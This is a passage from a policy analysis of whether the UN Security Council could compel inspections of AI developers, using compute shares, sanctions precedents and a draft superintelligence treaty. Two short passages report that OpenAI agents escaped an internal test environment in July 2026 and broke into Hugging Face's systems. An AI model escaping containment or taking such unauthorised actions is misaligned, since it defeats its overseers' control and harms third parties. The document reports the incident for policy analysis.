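Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone owned about a quarter. The full American share must be higher, because these figures leave out xAI and smaller American cloud companies.

Chinese companies owned just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). That figure excludes smuggled chips. Adding Epoch's central estimate of 660,000 smuggled chips would raise the Chinese share to 8–9%, close to the 10% Epoch gets from customs and production data.

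The United States hosts 72% of AI compute and the five American companies own 71%, but the similarity is mostly a coincidence. The first figure includes chips in the United States that other companies own, while the second includes chips that the five companies keep abroad. Epoch says that large American cloud companies often build data centres in other countries.

The difference between location and ownership matters most to the Council for these foreign data centres. Suppose it wanted to inspect an American-owned data centre in the United Arab Emirates. The order would bind the Emirati government, which has no veto, but the United States could veto it to protect the company. Looking only at location would therefore overestimate how much AI the Council could inspect.

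Chip ownership is also an incomplete measure, because most frontier developers rent their chips. OpenAI gets most of its compute from the American cloud companies Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic gets most of its from Amazon and Google. Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, which Epoch's total for China does not include.

### Notable models by country

The most direct measure of development comes from the AI Index, a yearly review by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. It uses Epoch's list of "notable" models, which are those that advanced the state of the art, had historical significance or attracted many citations. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) gives these counts for 2025:

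| Place | Notable models in 2025 |
|---|---|
| United States | 59 |
| China | 35 |
| South Korea | 8 |
| Canada | 1 |
| France | 1 |
| Hong Kong | 1 |
| Singapore | 1 |
| United Kingdom | 1 |

An earlier version of the same chapter, Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), listed 50 American models, 30 Chinese and 5 South Korean. The numbers rose because Epoch keeps adding models to its list. The earlier version used the February 2026 list, and the later one used the April list.

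Epoch's staff choose the models by hand, so the list does not include every model. A model counts for a country if at least one of its authors works at an institution there, regardless of where the developers trained it. A joint project can therefore count for two countries.

A bigger problem is that a world-leading model counts the same as a small one that researchers often cite. South Korea's eight models show that it has an active AI industry, but not how close the country is to the frontier.

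According to the Index, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek briefly matched the best American one in February 2025, and in March 2026 Anthropic's best model was only 2.7% ahead of its closest Chinese rival. The Index also says that many tests are becoming too easy to separate the best models, so these results should be read with some caution. Still, they suggest that China is a much stronger developer than its 5–10% of compute would imply, so an inspection system that covered only the United States would miss a lot of frontier AI.

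### The share beyond compulsory inspection

We can use the 2025 counts to estimate how many notable models come from places a veto would protect. The eight entries add up to 107. Hong Kong is part of China, so China's veto covers it.

If only the United States and China are exempt, 95 of the 107 models (59 + 35 + 1), or 89%, are protected. The Council could order inspections in the countries behind the other 12. If all five permanent members are exempt, France and the United Kingdom add one model each, and Russia adds none.

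The last case assumes that the United States would also use its veto to protect any country that hosts American-owned data centres. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all have data centres in Canada, Singapore and South Korea, so the Council could not inspect anything on the list.

| Who is exempt | Models out of reach | Models within reach |
|---|---|---|
| The United States and China | 95 (89%) | 12 (11%) |
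| All five permanent members | 97 (91%) | 10 (9%) |
| The five, plus hosts of American-owned data centres | 107 (100%) | 0 |

The earlier edition of the Index gives nearly the same result. By its counts, 91% of models are beyond inspection if only the United States and China are exempt, and 93% if all five permanent members are. Double counting doesn't change much either. The Index lists 102 models for 2025, so at least five of the 107 entries are repeats.

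The last row is probably too pessimistic. The United States would want to keep inspectors away from Microsoft's servers in Seoul, but it might not mind if they visited a South Korean company's own data centre. A resolution could exempt foreign-owned sites, but this would create a loophole, because a local developer could train on rented American-owned chips.

The share left for the Council to inspect is slightly larger when measured by compute. The United States and China host about 82% of AI compute, which leaves 18%. Subtracting the shares of France and the United Kingdom would reduce this somewhat, and subtracting American-owned data centres in other countries would reduce it further, perhaps by a lot. Epoch has not published a breakdown of chip ownership by country, so we can't work out how much would remain.

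By all three measures, frontier AI is concentrated in two states with vetoes, the United States and China. The claim is strongest for models and weakest for the location of chips.

### How long the concentration will last

Falling costs will let more countries build AI systems that only the leaders can build today. AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year, according to Epoch. The most powerful AI supercomputer in March 2025, xAI's Colossus in Tennessee, contained about $7 billion of hardware. If chips keep improving at this rate, an equally powerful system would cost about $1.9 billion five years later, which many governments and large companies could afford.

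Pilz and colleagues found that the hardware cost of the leading AI supercomputers has roughly doubled every year. If this continues, the leading system in 2030 will cost about $200 billion, contain two million chips and need as much power as nine nuclear reactors produce. Very few countries outside the United States and China could pay for such a system.

If the Council limited the size of training runs in 2026, only a few developers might be able to exceed the limit at first, nearly all of them American or Chinese. By 2030, developers in many other countries could exceed it too. Inspectors would then have more work in countries without a veto, even though the most capable models would still come from the United States and China.

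Open-weight models also spread the technology, because their developers publish the trained model for anyone to download and run on their own computers. Epoch describes open-weight models such as DeepSeek's as not too far behind the frontier in quality. A country could therefore use a model close to the frontier without training one, and inspectors looking for large training runs there would find none.

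Better training methods could also reduce the need for chips. The AI Index reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, performs about as well on several tests as xAI's Grok 4, which is roughly 90 times larger. But the Index also reports that on a difficult mathematics competition, a model from the OLMo 3 family scored 78%, while four leading commercial models scored between 91% and 96%. Small developers can get close to the leaders on some tasks, but these results are not good evidence that they could overtake them.

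China's position depends heavily on chips it can't freely buy. Epoch expects Huawei, the main Chinese maker of AI chips, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory chips, that figure could fall to around 1% by 2028. Huawei's large data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2. If these estimates are right, the American share of AI compute will grow over the next few years, although Chinese companies have so far built strong models with much less compute than American companies.

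National shares of AI compute could still change quickly. The world's stock tripled in 2025, so two-thirds of the capacity in place at the end of that year was less than a year old. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts recent growth in chip sales, measured by computing power, at about 2.5 times a year. A country that started buying on a large scale could become important within two or three years.

Several countries have ambitious plans. The sites below come from Epoch's mid-2025 list of planned data centres, and some of the dates are guesses:

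| Site | Planned power | Planned date | Builder or main user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abu Dhabi, United Arab Emirates | 5 gigawatts | 2030 | G42, an Emirati company, with several American companies |
| Southwestern South Korea | 3 gigawatts | 2028 | Private backers |
| Neom, Saudi Arabia | 1.5 gigawatts | 2031 | DataVolt |
| France | 1 gigawatt | 2028 | Mistral, a French AI company |
| Jamnagar, India | 1 gigawatt | 2027 | Reliance Industries |

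Epoch very roughly estimates that the Abu Dhabi campus could hold 20 million H100-equivalents, as many as companies had sold worldwide by the end of 2025. Even if the world's stock only doubled each year, it would reach 640 million by the end of 2030, and the campus would hold about 3% of it. The war with Iran might delay construction. In April 2026 Epoch warned that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow data centre expansion and disrupt Gulf investment.

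The Gulf projects would probably change where the chips are more than who controls them. G42 will build the Abu Dhabi campus, but American companies will help run it and OpenAI plans to use part of it, so the United States would have a reason to protect the Emirates from inspection. The plans in India and Saudi Arabia could matter more to the Council, because local companies are leading them.

The largest American developers hold a growing share of the world's compute. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of the operational supply at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute has been quadrupling every year while the world's total triples. If both companies kept up that pace, their combined share would double in about two and a half years. Epoch adds that this can't continue for long without a huge increase in chip spending, which is already near $1 trillion a year.

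Frontier AI will therefore probably stay concentrated in states with a veto for several years. The concentration is likely to weaken much sooner for models a year or two behind the frontier, and some of those may be dangerous enough to need inspection.

### What the permanent members have told the Council

The United Kingdom brought AI to the Security Council for the first time in July 2023. The Council discussed it again in December 2024, September 2025 and September 2026, and in November 2026 during a debate on technology and conflict. The permanent members' statements give some idea of how they might vote on an inspectorate, but commit them to very little.

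The American position has changed completely. In December 2024 Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, chaired a Security Council meeting and said the Council should use its collective power to "help set, update and eventually enforce international norms on AI", according to the official record, *Maintenance of international peace and security* (UN Security Council, 2024). He did not explain how the Council would enforce these norms, or whether it could enforce them against American companies.

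Donald Trump returned to the presidency a month later. In September 2025 his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Council that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control and global governance of AI. At the September 2026 meeting he said that rapid progress at the frontier was no reason to press the pause button (尚 and 谭, 2026, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, Xinhua). An inspectorate with power over American data centres would be the kind of centralised control that Kratsios rejected. A later president could return to something like Blinken's position, but Blinken did not offer to open American laboratories to inspection.

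China sounds much more favourable to the UN. At the July 2023 meeting its ambassador, Zhang Jun, supported a central coordinating role for the UN in setting principles for AI. In November 2026 his successor, Fu Cong, asked states to support the UN as the main channel for governing technology worldwide, according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026).

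But China also insists that countries should be able to govern AI according to their own conditions. In the same November speech, Fu opposed using technological advantage to violate other states' sovereignty or interfere in their internal affairs. He also criticised governments that define national security too broadly and put up technological barriers, probably referring to American limits on chip exports to China. China could support a UN forum that writes general principles and still argue that compulsory inspection violates its sovereignty.

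Russia has been more openly sceptical. In July 2023 its deputy ambassador, Dmitry Polyanskiy, questioned whether the Council should be discussing AI at all and said experts should discuss it elsewhere. In September 2026 another Russian deputy ambassador said states should decide at the national level how to keep AI under human control. Shang and Tan reported that he wanted international dialogue to be intergovernmental and to proceed by consensus. A consensus rule would in effect give every country a veto.

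Russia prefers to take AI to the General Assembly. In November 2026 an Assembly committee approved a Russian draft resolution saying that AI should not be the exclusive privilege of a few states or companies. The vote was 79 to 57, with 42 abstentions, according to *尽管西方反对，俄罗斯仍在联合国推动通过一项人工智能决议* (2026), a report from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. The draft explicitly excludes military uses of AI and calls for more access to the technology for developing countries. The full Assembly was due to consider it in December. Russia has few frontier developers to protect, but it could still veto an inspectorate because it dislikes the precedent.

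France has gone furthest towards international oversight. It convened the September 2026 meeting, where its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, called for common rules under the UN, stronger safeguards and a global mechanism to govern AI. He said AI's capabilities should develop at the same pace as people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks.

The United Kingdom has put more emphasis on what governments do at home. In September 2025 David Lammy, the deputy prime minister, told the Council that the answer was resilience, meaning learning to use AI and building it safely into society. He pointed to Britain's AI Security Institute, according to a transcript of the UN Security Council's *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). A year later the foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said that governments must ensure that AI is safe and AI companies are transparent.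 Neither country's statements rule out support for inspections, though each would find it easier to support them in principle than to open its own laboratories.

Some smaller members have been more direct about the Council's problem. In December 2024 Switzerland pointed out that the countries leading AI development sit on the Council, and said this gave them a special responsibility. Ecuador said that geopolitical conflict should not prevent the eventual creation of an international body to regulate the physical products that make up AI. Such a body could presumably track chips.

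### Expert evidence and the Secretary-General's proposal

The Council has heard conflicting advice about the dangers of AI. In December 2024 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, said there was no evidence that current AI posed any existential risk. In September 2026 the Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the Council that the dangers were "real and imminent", according to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026).

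In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment during an internal evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days. An incident like this gives the Council more evidence to consider if it ever has to decide whether AI development threatens international peace. But both companies have their headquarters in the United States, which could veto any order that followed.

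The experts and company heads who addressed the Council have mostly proposed voluntary cooperation. In 2025 Bengio asked for more work on verification technology, because countries that don't trust each other need a way to check that an agreement is working. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed evaluation and verification systems that would let states assess what frontier models can do. He also suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Sam Altman of OpenAI called for common standards and a fast system for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

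In July 2023 Guterres welcomed calls for a new UN entity to administer international arrangements for monitoring AI. In November 2026 he asked states to agree on basic requirements for frontier AI, common ways to evaluate and verify its risks, and safeguards that match those risks. Xinhua reports that he also said the companies that build these systems must be accountable, as companies in aviation, medicine and nuclear energy are.

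The two UN bodies he wants to build his global framework on have no power to inspect. The scientific panel assesses evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum for governments. Any duty to admit inspectors would have to come from an agreement between states or from the Security Council.

Published accounts of these meetings mention no offer from the United States or China to admit outside inspectors to its AI developers. The two countries reached a much narrower agreement on AI in November 2024, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that only humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That agreement required no inspectors and did not limit what American or Chinese companies could build.

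## Using the Council against smaller AI-developing states

The United States and China can each veto Security Council inspections of their own AI developers, but if a third country seemed close to training a model that alarmed them both, neither would have a reason to use its veto. A similar shared fear led the five permanent members to vote together against North Korea's nuclear programme from 2006 to 2017 and against Iran's from 2006 to 2010, so those votes are good evidence of what the Council could do about a smaller state developing AI.

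### What an inspection would need

An inspection of a smaller developer would depend on five conditions:

1. The Council finds that the AI project threatens the peace.
2. At least nine members vote for the inspection.
3. No permanent member vetoes it.
4. The inspectors know which site to enter, or which shipments of chips to follow.
5. The inspectors can recognise a dangerous training run when they see one.

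The Council would have a harder time finding a threat to international peace in an AI project than in nuclear proliferation. Resolution 1887 of 2009, included in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), reaffirms that the spread of weapons of mass destruction threatens international peace. It also says that breaches of non-proliferation obligations shall be brought to the Council, which decides whether each one is a threat. Nearly every country had accepted such obligations by treaty, so the Council could cite a breach, whereas an AI project would not violate any comparable obligation.

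Sponsors also cannot count on getting the nine votes they need. If all five permanent members vote yes, the sponsors need four of the ten elected members. If China and Russia abstain, they need six. Seven elected members can defeat any draft by abstaining together, and Africa, Asia, and Latin America and the Caribbean hold seven of the elected seats. Governments in those regions are likely to ask why the inspectors are coming to them.

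Whether anyone could find the site depends mainly on its size. The table shows estimates by Scher and colleagues of how easily governments could locate AI chips. It also shows how long each cluster would take to perform 10²⁴ operations, calculated from their assumptions about chip speed. Their draft agreement would ban larger training runs.

| Cluster size, in H100-equivalents | Could governments find it? | Time to perform 10²⁴ operations |
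|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Yes, it is hard to hide | 3 hours |
| 10,000 | Probably | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days |
| 100 | Finding anything smaller may be quite difficult | 4 months |

DeepSeek-R1, a leading Chinese model when it came out in January 2025, took about four times as much computing as the proposed limit. A cluster of 1,000 chips, which governments might not find, could match that in about seven weeks. Better training methods will make such projects easier to hide. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. On that trend, a project that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 370 in three years.

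Tracing chips might work better than looking for buildings. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines needed to print them. Inspectors could start from sales records and look for chips that never reached their declared buyer. This would help much less with chips that smugglers have already resold several times.

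Inspectors inside a data centre could tell more easily whether its chips were training a new model than what an existing model was doing. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so the cabling is a useful clue. Finding qualified inspectors could be harder. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical researchers. Most of those companies are American or Chinese, so a smaller country could reasonably worry that the inspectors used to work for its competitors and might do so again.

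### How the permanent members voted on North Korea

From July 2006 to December 2017 the Council unanimously adopted 11 resolutions against North Korea's nuclear and missile programmes, although China was North Korea's treaty ally throughout. SIPRI's *UN Security Council voting record on Resolutions 1718 and 1874* (2016) records both China and the United States voting for the resolutions that followed the first two nuclear tests.

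The Council ordered North Korea to abandon its nuclear weapons completely, verifiably and irreversibly, and ordered every other country to restrict trade with it until it did. The early resolutions dealt mostly with weapons, but by 2016 states had to inspect all cargo going to or from North Korea. Resolution 2397, the last of the 11, capped the country's imports of refined oil at 500,000 barrels a year and told other governments to send North Korean workers home within 24 months, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Tightens Sanctions on Democratic People’s Republic of Korea* (2017).

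None of this stopped North Korea's weapons programme. The country carried out five of its six nuclear tests after October 2006, when the Council first ordered it to stop testing, and launched an intercontinental missile in November 2017.

The permanent members' agreement was already strained by then. Nikki Haley, the American ambassador, thanked China for working with her on Resolution 2397, but China's representative criticised countries that imposed their own additional sanctions, and Russia's complained about last-minute changes to the text. Under the resolution, more nuclear or long-range missile tests would lead to further cuts in fuel. North Korea resumed long-range launches in 2022, and that May China and Russia vetoed an American draft that would have made those cuts. Russia ended the panel of experts two years later. The Council still discusses North Korea, most recently at an open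 briefing on 30 April 2026 listed in Security Council Report's *UN Documents for DPRK (North Korea)*, but it has not tightened the sanctions since 2017.

### How they voted on Iran

All five permanent members also voted for each of the six resolutions on Iran's nuclear programme between 2006 and 2010. The details below, including votes in favour, against and abstaining, come from the Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolutions on Iran*.

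| Date | Resolution | Vote | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2006 | 1696 | 14–1–0 | Demanded that Iran suspend uranium enrichment |
| December 2006 | 1737 | 15–0–0 | Banned trade in listed nuclear and missile goods |
| March 2007 | 1747 | 15–0–0 | Added arms from Iran to the trade ban and froze more assets |
| March 2008 | 1803 | 14–0–1 | Banned travel by some officials and called for cargo inspections |
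| September 2008 | 1835 | 15–0–0 | Repeated earlier demands without new sanctions |
| June 2010 | 1929 | 12–2–1 | Widened the arms embargo and created the panel of experts |

The opposition came from elected members. Qatar voted against the first demand, and Indonesia abstained in 2008 because it doubted that more sanctions would work. Brazil and Turkey, which had just negotiated their own nuclear arrangement with Iran, voted no in 2010. Brazil's ambassador said that sanctions would make ordinary Iranians suffer and help those who did not want a peaceful solution, according to the United Nations' *Statements by National Governments* (2010).

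Some of the Council's measures against Iran would suit AI quite well. Resolution 1737 called on states to prevent the specialised teaching of Iranians in subjects that would help the nuclear programme, and a resolution on AI could do the same for the skills needed to train large models. Resolution 1803 called on states to search the cargo of two Iranian carriers if they had reasonable grounds for suspicion, and states that did so had to report the grounds and the results within five working days. Customs officers could search for AI chips under the same rules, without any UN inspector having to enter the country under suspicion.

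Iran said it was willing to negotiate but refused to suspend enrichment, as The Iran Primer's *The U.N. Resolutions* recounts. More than seven years passed between the Council's first demand and an interim deal in November 2013, in which Iran accepted temporary limits. The full nuclear deal followed in 2015, but the United States left it in 2018 and restored its own sanctions. Wasil and colleagues note that Iran kept to the limits at first but reduced its compliance as the American sanctions intensified. By September 2025 the permanent members were openly divided over restoring the UN sanctions, and China's ambassador spoke of "major discrepancies" within the Council, according to Global Issues' *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief* (2025).

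The permanent members could therefore agree on demands and penalties for years, even when the target was a friend of one of them. They had much less success in getting inspectors admitted. The IAEA worked in Iran under agreements that Iran had accepted, and North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors in 2009. Sanctions also work slowly. Seven years of pressure may be tolerable when a country needs many years to build a bomb, but a large AI training run takes only months.

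The Council also had clearer evidence than it would have for AI. Seismographs around the world pick up a nuclear test within minutes, and the IAEA had formally reported Iran's breaches before the first vote. A training run produces no comparable signal, so members would probably argue first about whether it had happened.

### Case A: an isolated state training on smuggled chips

Suppose a heavily sanctioned country with no protector has bought 20,000 smuggled H100-equivalents and put them in one building. This is plausible, since it is about 3% of the number Epoch AI thinks had reached China illegally by the end of 2025. At the speeds Scher and colleagues assume, the cluster could complete in about two months a training run 100 times their limit.

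The Council could in principle act against this country. Intelligence agencies could probably find the building, smuggling makes an innocent explanation less convincing, and no permanent member would lose anything by voting yes. But the government could refuse to let the inspectors in. The Council could then ban chip sales to the country, which might stop the next training run but not the one already under way. Stopping the current run would probably take a credible threat of force, as getting inspectors into Syria did in 2013.

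It is hard to find a real country that fits the description. North Korea is the obvious candidate, and Resolution 2397 already forbids all states from supplying it with industrial machinery under customs codes 84 and 85, which include computers and chips. NK News' *Resolution 2397 bans N. Korea from buying all machinery* interprets this as covering all machinery and electronics. The ban has no end date, so Russia cannot end it by vetoing a renewal. But Russia could veto an order to send inspectors, and probably would, because it now depends on North Korean weapons and soldiers. Russia and China have both protected Iran since 2025. States that every permanent member is willing to abandon may be rarer now than in 2006.

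### Case B: a Gulf state hosting a US-owned data centre

If China accused an American company of training a dangerous model at a known data centre in the United Arab Emirates and proposed an inspection, the United States could veto the resolution even if the other 14 Council members supported it. The United States would have commercial and military reasons to keep foreign inspectors out.

If the United States did agree, it would hardly need the Council, because it could press the company directly or stop licensing new chip exports to the Emirates. A resolution might still be useful if a local customer renting the chips were doing the suspicious work and the Emirati government refused to hand over its records. The United States could then support an inspection limited to that customer.

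### Case C: a US ally with its own leading laboratory

The last hypothetical case is a South Korean company that trains a frontier model in South Korea on its own chips. South Korea has no veto, so the Council could legally order an inspection. But the United States has a defence treaty with South Korea and would be very unlikely to let China or Russia use the Council against it. If the company were in France or the United Kingdom, its own government could veto the inspection.

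South Korea's nuclear history suggests what would happen if the ally really had broken a rule. In 2004 it admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium a few years earlier. The IAEA's board expressed serious concern but did not refer the country to the Security Council. The board had good reasons, since the amounts were small and South Korea cooperated with the investigation, but the country also had powerful allies. Washington would probably put private pressure on an American ally with a worrying AI project, and the Council would learn of the project late or not at all.

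The Council can reach only the isolated state without American cooperation, and that state is the least likely of the three to train a leading model.

### Why the United States and China would probably have to agree first

The votes on North Korea and Iran mostly ratified deals that governments had already made. The United States and China negotiated the text of Resolution 2397 before the other members voted on it. On Iran, the five permanent members and Germany combined sanctions with negotiations, which diplomats called a "dual-track approach". The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which underlies both cases, began in a similar way, with identical drafts that the United States and the Soviet Union presented in 1967.

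An AI inspectorate would need this kind of preparation even more, because someone has to decide how large a training run is too large. If American officials wrote the limit alone, China would suspect them of trying to hold back its partners, and the United States would be just as suspicious of a limit written by China. Each would also want to know that stopping a third country would not simply help the other. An agreement that covered both countries' own training runs would largely settle these doubts.

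The United States and China could agree on a limit, accept it themselves, and ask the Council to make it binding on every other UN member. They would still need Russia, France and the United Kingdom not to veto the resolution. Russia might agree not to veto it in return for a concession on another issue, such as Ukraine.

In an emergency, the Council might act without a general agreement between the United States and China. The two countries never agreed on limits for their own nuclear arsenals, but they voted together against North Korea's. They could do the same about a single AI project that alarmed them both. A permanent inspectorate with authority over dozens of countries would be a much bigger step, and China seems unlikely to vote for one that left American companies unrestricted.

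### The draft agreement on superintelligence

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in California, published a detailed plan for such an agreement in November 2025. The plan aims to prevent artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

Countries that join would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need advance approval. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. These limits would apply to the United States and China too, and the banned range includes models already on the market in 2025.

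The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council, which could admit other members later. It would set policy, adopt the budget, appoint the director of a technical body and approve challenge inspections of suspicious sites. Both countries would have to agree to each of these decisions, and either could veto the technical body's decisions. In urgent cases the director could tighten the limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it.

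Any member country could ask for a challenge inspection. If the Executive Council approved it, the host would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in, and officials could search people and vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. The host and the requesting country would both have to accept the inspectors. No country would have to allow more than 20 challenge inspections a year.

The voting rule is a serious weakness. A challenge inspection would go ahead only if every member of the Executive Council voted for it, so the United States could veto an inspection of an American site or an ally's, just as it could in the Security Council. Scher and colleagues say they modelled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that convention an inspection goes ahead unless a three-quarters vote stops it.

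Other parts of the draft make up for some of this. Inspectors would already be working at the declared data centres, and American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve each medium-sized training run in writing. Both countries would also keep spying on each other, and the draft forbids them to interfere with methods such as satellite surveillance. If the United States vetoed an inspection that China had good reason to want, China could treat the veto as evidence of cheating and leave. The veto would therefore do the most damage at undeclared sites, where there is no routine inspection.

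Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the equipment to make them, to countries that stay out, and would need authorisation to sell them other advanced chips. Scher and colleagues add that members could cut off those countries' access to rented chips and to AI models over the internet. A member that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and remove or disable its large chip clusters first. The Council was milder on nuclear exports in Resolution 1887, which encourages suppliers to reserve the right to take their equipment back if the buyer ends or breaks its inspection agreement with the IAEA.

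The draft's last resort against an outsider, sabotage or bombing in self-defence, has a weak legal basis. Article 51 of the UN Charter allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and a training run is not an armed attack. Members would promise not to treat a justified strike as aggression, but an outsider would not have. Security Council authorisation would solve the legal problem, which is a good reason for the draft to make the Council more than one item on a list of earlier steps.

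The Council would also have difficulty covering Taiwan. It makes most of the world's AI chips but is not a UN member, and China regards it as part of its territory. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement for Taiwan's nuclear sites, which the IAEA inspects under an agreement that also involves the United States.

### Are unequal rules worth accepting?

Smaller countries could fairly object that the two states with the most dangerous technology would be policing everyone else. A country that has done nothing wrong would have to open its data centres, while the companies most likely to build a dangerous model would face no compulsory inspection. Many governments would resist, and could do so by abstaining in the Council, ignoring smuggling or building smaller clusters that are harder to find.

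The usual reply is that most countries have already accepted a similar bargain in the NPT. The treaty recognises only the Council's five permanent members as nuclear-weapon states and requires all other parties to do without nuclear weapons and accept inspections. In return, those parties keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy, and all parties promise to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. The treaty has 191 parties and was extended indefinitely in 1995. When Egypt voted for Resolution 2397, its ambassador said he was protecting the credibility of the NPT, but added that the treaty must bind states without discrimination.

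This is a good reply to the claim that countries will never accept unequal rules, but it also suggests that they expect something in return. Wasil and colleagues point out that the IAEA and the chemical weapons inspectorate both help their members with peaceful uses of the technologies they oversee, and suggest that an AI agreement could share safe applications. For example, the United States and China could offer cheap access to their models, or chips for hospitals and universities.

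But the bargain would be harder to strike for AI. A country can run a nuclear power station without having a bomb, whereas the same general-purpose model might both design medicines and help with a cyberattack. The nuclear powers have also given smaller states reasons to distrust promises. More than half a century after the NPT took effect, all five nuclear powers it recognizes still have nuclear weapons, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026. A government might conclude that any temporary disadvantage it accepts in AI will become permanent.

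The NPT's record is also less reassuring if one failure could be catastrophic. India, Israel and Pakistan built nuclear weapons without ever joining the treaty, and North Korea built them after leaving it. Most people would call the treaty a success for limiting the exceptions to four. Scher and colleagues think a single superintelligence built outside their agreement would be as dangerous as a nuclear war, so by their standards even one exception would be too many.

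The objection is much stronger against a Council inspectorate that exempts the leading AI states than against the draft agreement. Under the draft, American and Chinese companies would face the same training limits as everyone else, and the inequality would lie in who makes the decisions. That is still unfair, but easier to defend than a rule that applies only to weaker states.

### Would inspecting only smaller developers reduce the risk?

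Inspecting smaller AI-developing states would probably bring only a small benefit. Places outside the United States and China produced 11% of notable models in 2025. If they also cause 11% of the danger, and inspections remove half of that, the total danger would fall by about 5%. Their true share of the danger could be lower, because the United States and China build the most capable models, or higher, if one of the smaller developers is unusually reckless.

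The value of inspecting smaller states also depends on which danger the inspectors are trying to prevent. If the main fear is losing control of the most advanced AI, the leading developers will reach the dangerous point first, and inspections elsewhere will come too late. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 came from an American company's internal test. If the main fear is that somebody will use AI to make a biological weapon, a model a year or two behind the frontier might be enough, so smaller developers matter more. Even then, the inspectors would miss a country that had downloaded an open-weight model.

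Inspecting smaller developers could help indirectly if it made the United States and China less afraid to slow down. But American and Chinese companies often justify their speed by pointing to each other, and Scher and colleagues think the next closest competitor is probably a couple of years behind. Removing that competitor would do little to reduce the pressure. Inspections might even make the race worse if engineers and investors moved from inspected countries to the United States and China, which nobody could inspect.

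A better argument for starting with smaller states is that inspectors need to learn how to do this work. After a few years of counting chips and checking training records in cooperative countries, they would know which methods worked and how companies tried to get around them. Countries could volunteer for these inspections without a Council order, and the experience would reduce the risk far more if the United States and China later let the same inspectors in.

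## Using the Council against non-state actors

Inspections of countries would do little to stop a terrorist group or criminal gang from using somebody else's AI model. But the Security Council can also order every UN member to pass and enforce laws against private people and groups. It did this in 2001 to stop the financing of terrorism, and in 2004 to keep weapons of mass destruction out of private hands. Neither order relies on UN inspectors.

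### Resolutions 1373 and 1540

The Council adopted Resolution 1373 on 28 September 2001, 17 days after the attacks on New York and Washington. Acting under Chapter VII, it ordered all states to make financing terrorism a crime, freeze terrorists' assets and deny them shelter. It also created a Counter-Terrorism Committee to monitor how states carried out these orders. The Council's binding orders had usually dealt with a particular country or conflict, but this one applied everywhere and had no end date. At the Security Council's *4950th meeting* (2004), Angola's ambassador called it an "unprecedented step".

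Resolution 1540 followed on 28 April 2004, and the vote was unanimous, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Decides All States Shall Act to Prevent Proliferation* (2004). Two months earlier the Pakistani physicist A. Q. Khan had confessed on television to running a network that sold help to other countries' nuclear programmes. The existing treaties dealt mainly with governments and left gaps for private dealers and terrorists. The text, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies reprints, has four main parts:

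1. States must not support non-state actors that try to get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or the means to deliver them.
2. States must pass and enforce laws that forbid non-state actors to make, acquire, possess, transport or use these weapons. The laws must also cover attempts, accomplices and financing.
3. States must control the materials, which means keeping account of them, guarding them, policing borders and licensing exports.
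4. States should send a first report on all this to a new committee within six months.

The first three parts are orders. For the reports, the Council only "calls upon" states, which diplomats usually read as a request.

President George W. Bush started the process by asking for a resolution in September 2003, and an American draft circulated among the five permanent members from December, according to Reaching Critical Will's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*. Pakistan, then an elected member of the Council, complained that the five had negotiated for five months. Datan's *Security Council Resolution 1540* (2005) describes how a plan aimed mainly at countering proliferation became a narrower code of conduct that all five could accept. For example, China secured the removal of a reference to interdiction (stopping suspicious shipments).

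Other governments were heard late in the process. Six countries asked for a public debate, and more than a quarter of the UN's members signed up to speak at it on 22 April. The Arms Control Association reported that many feared the Council was preparing to authorise sanctions or force. The sponsors had already added a mention of disarmament to the preamble, and after the debate they extended the committee's first mandate from six months to two years. The Council adopted the text on 28 April. The resolution had seven sponsors, including every permanent member except China, which still voted for it (UN Security Council, 2004).

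### What the 1540 committee can check

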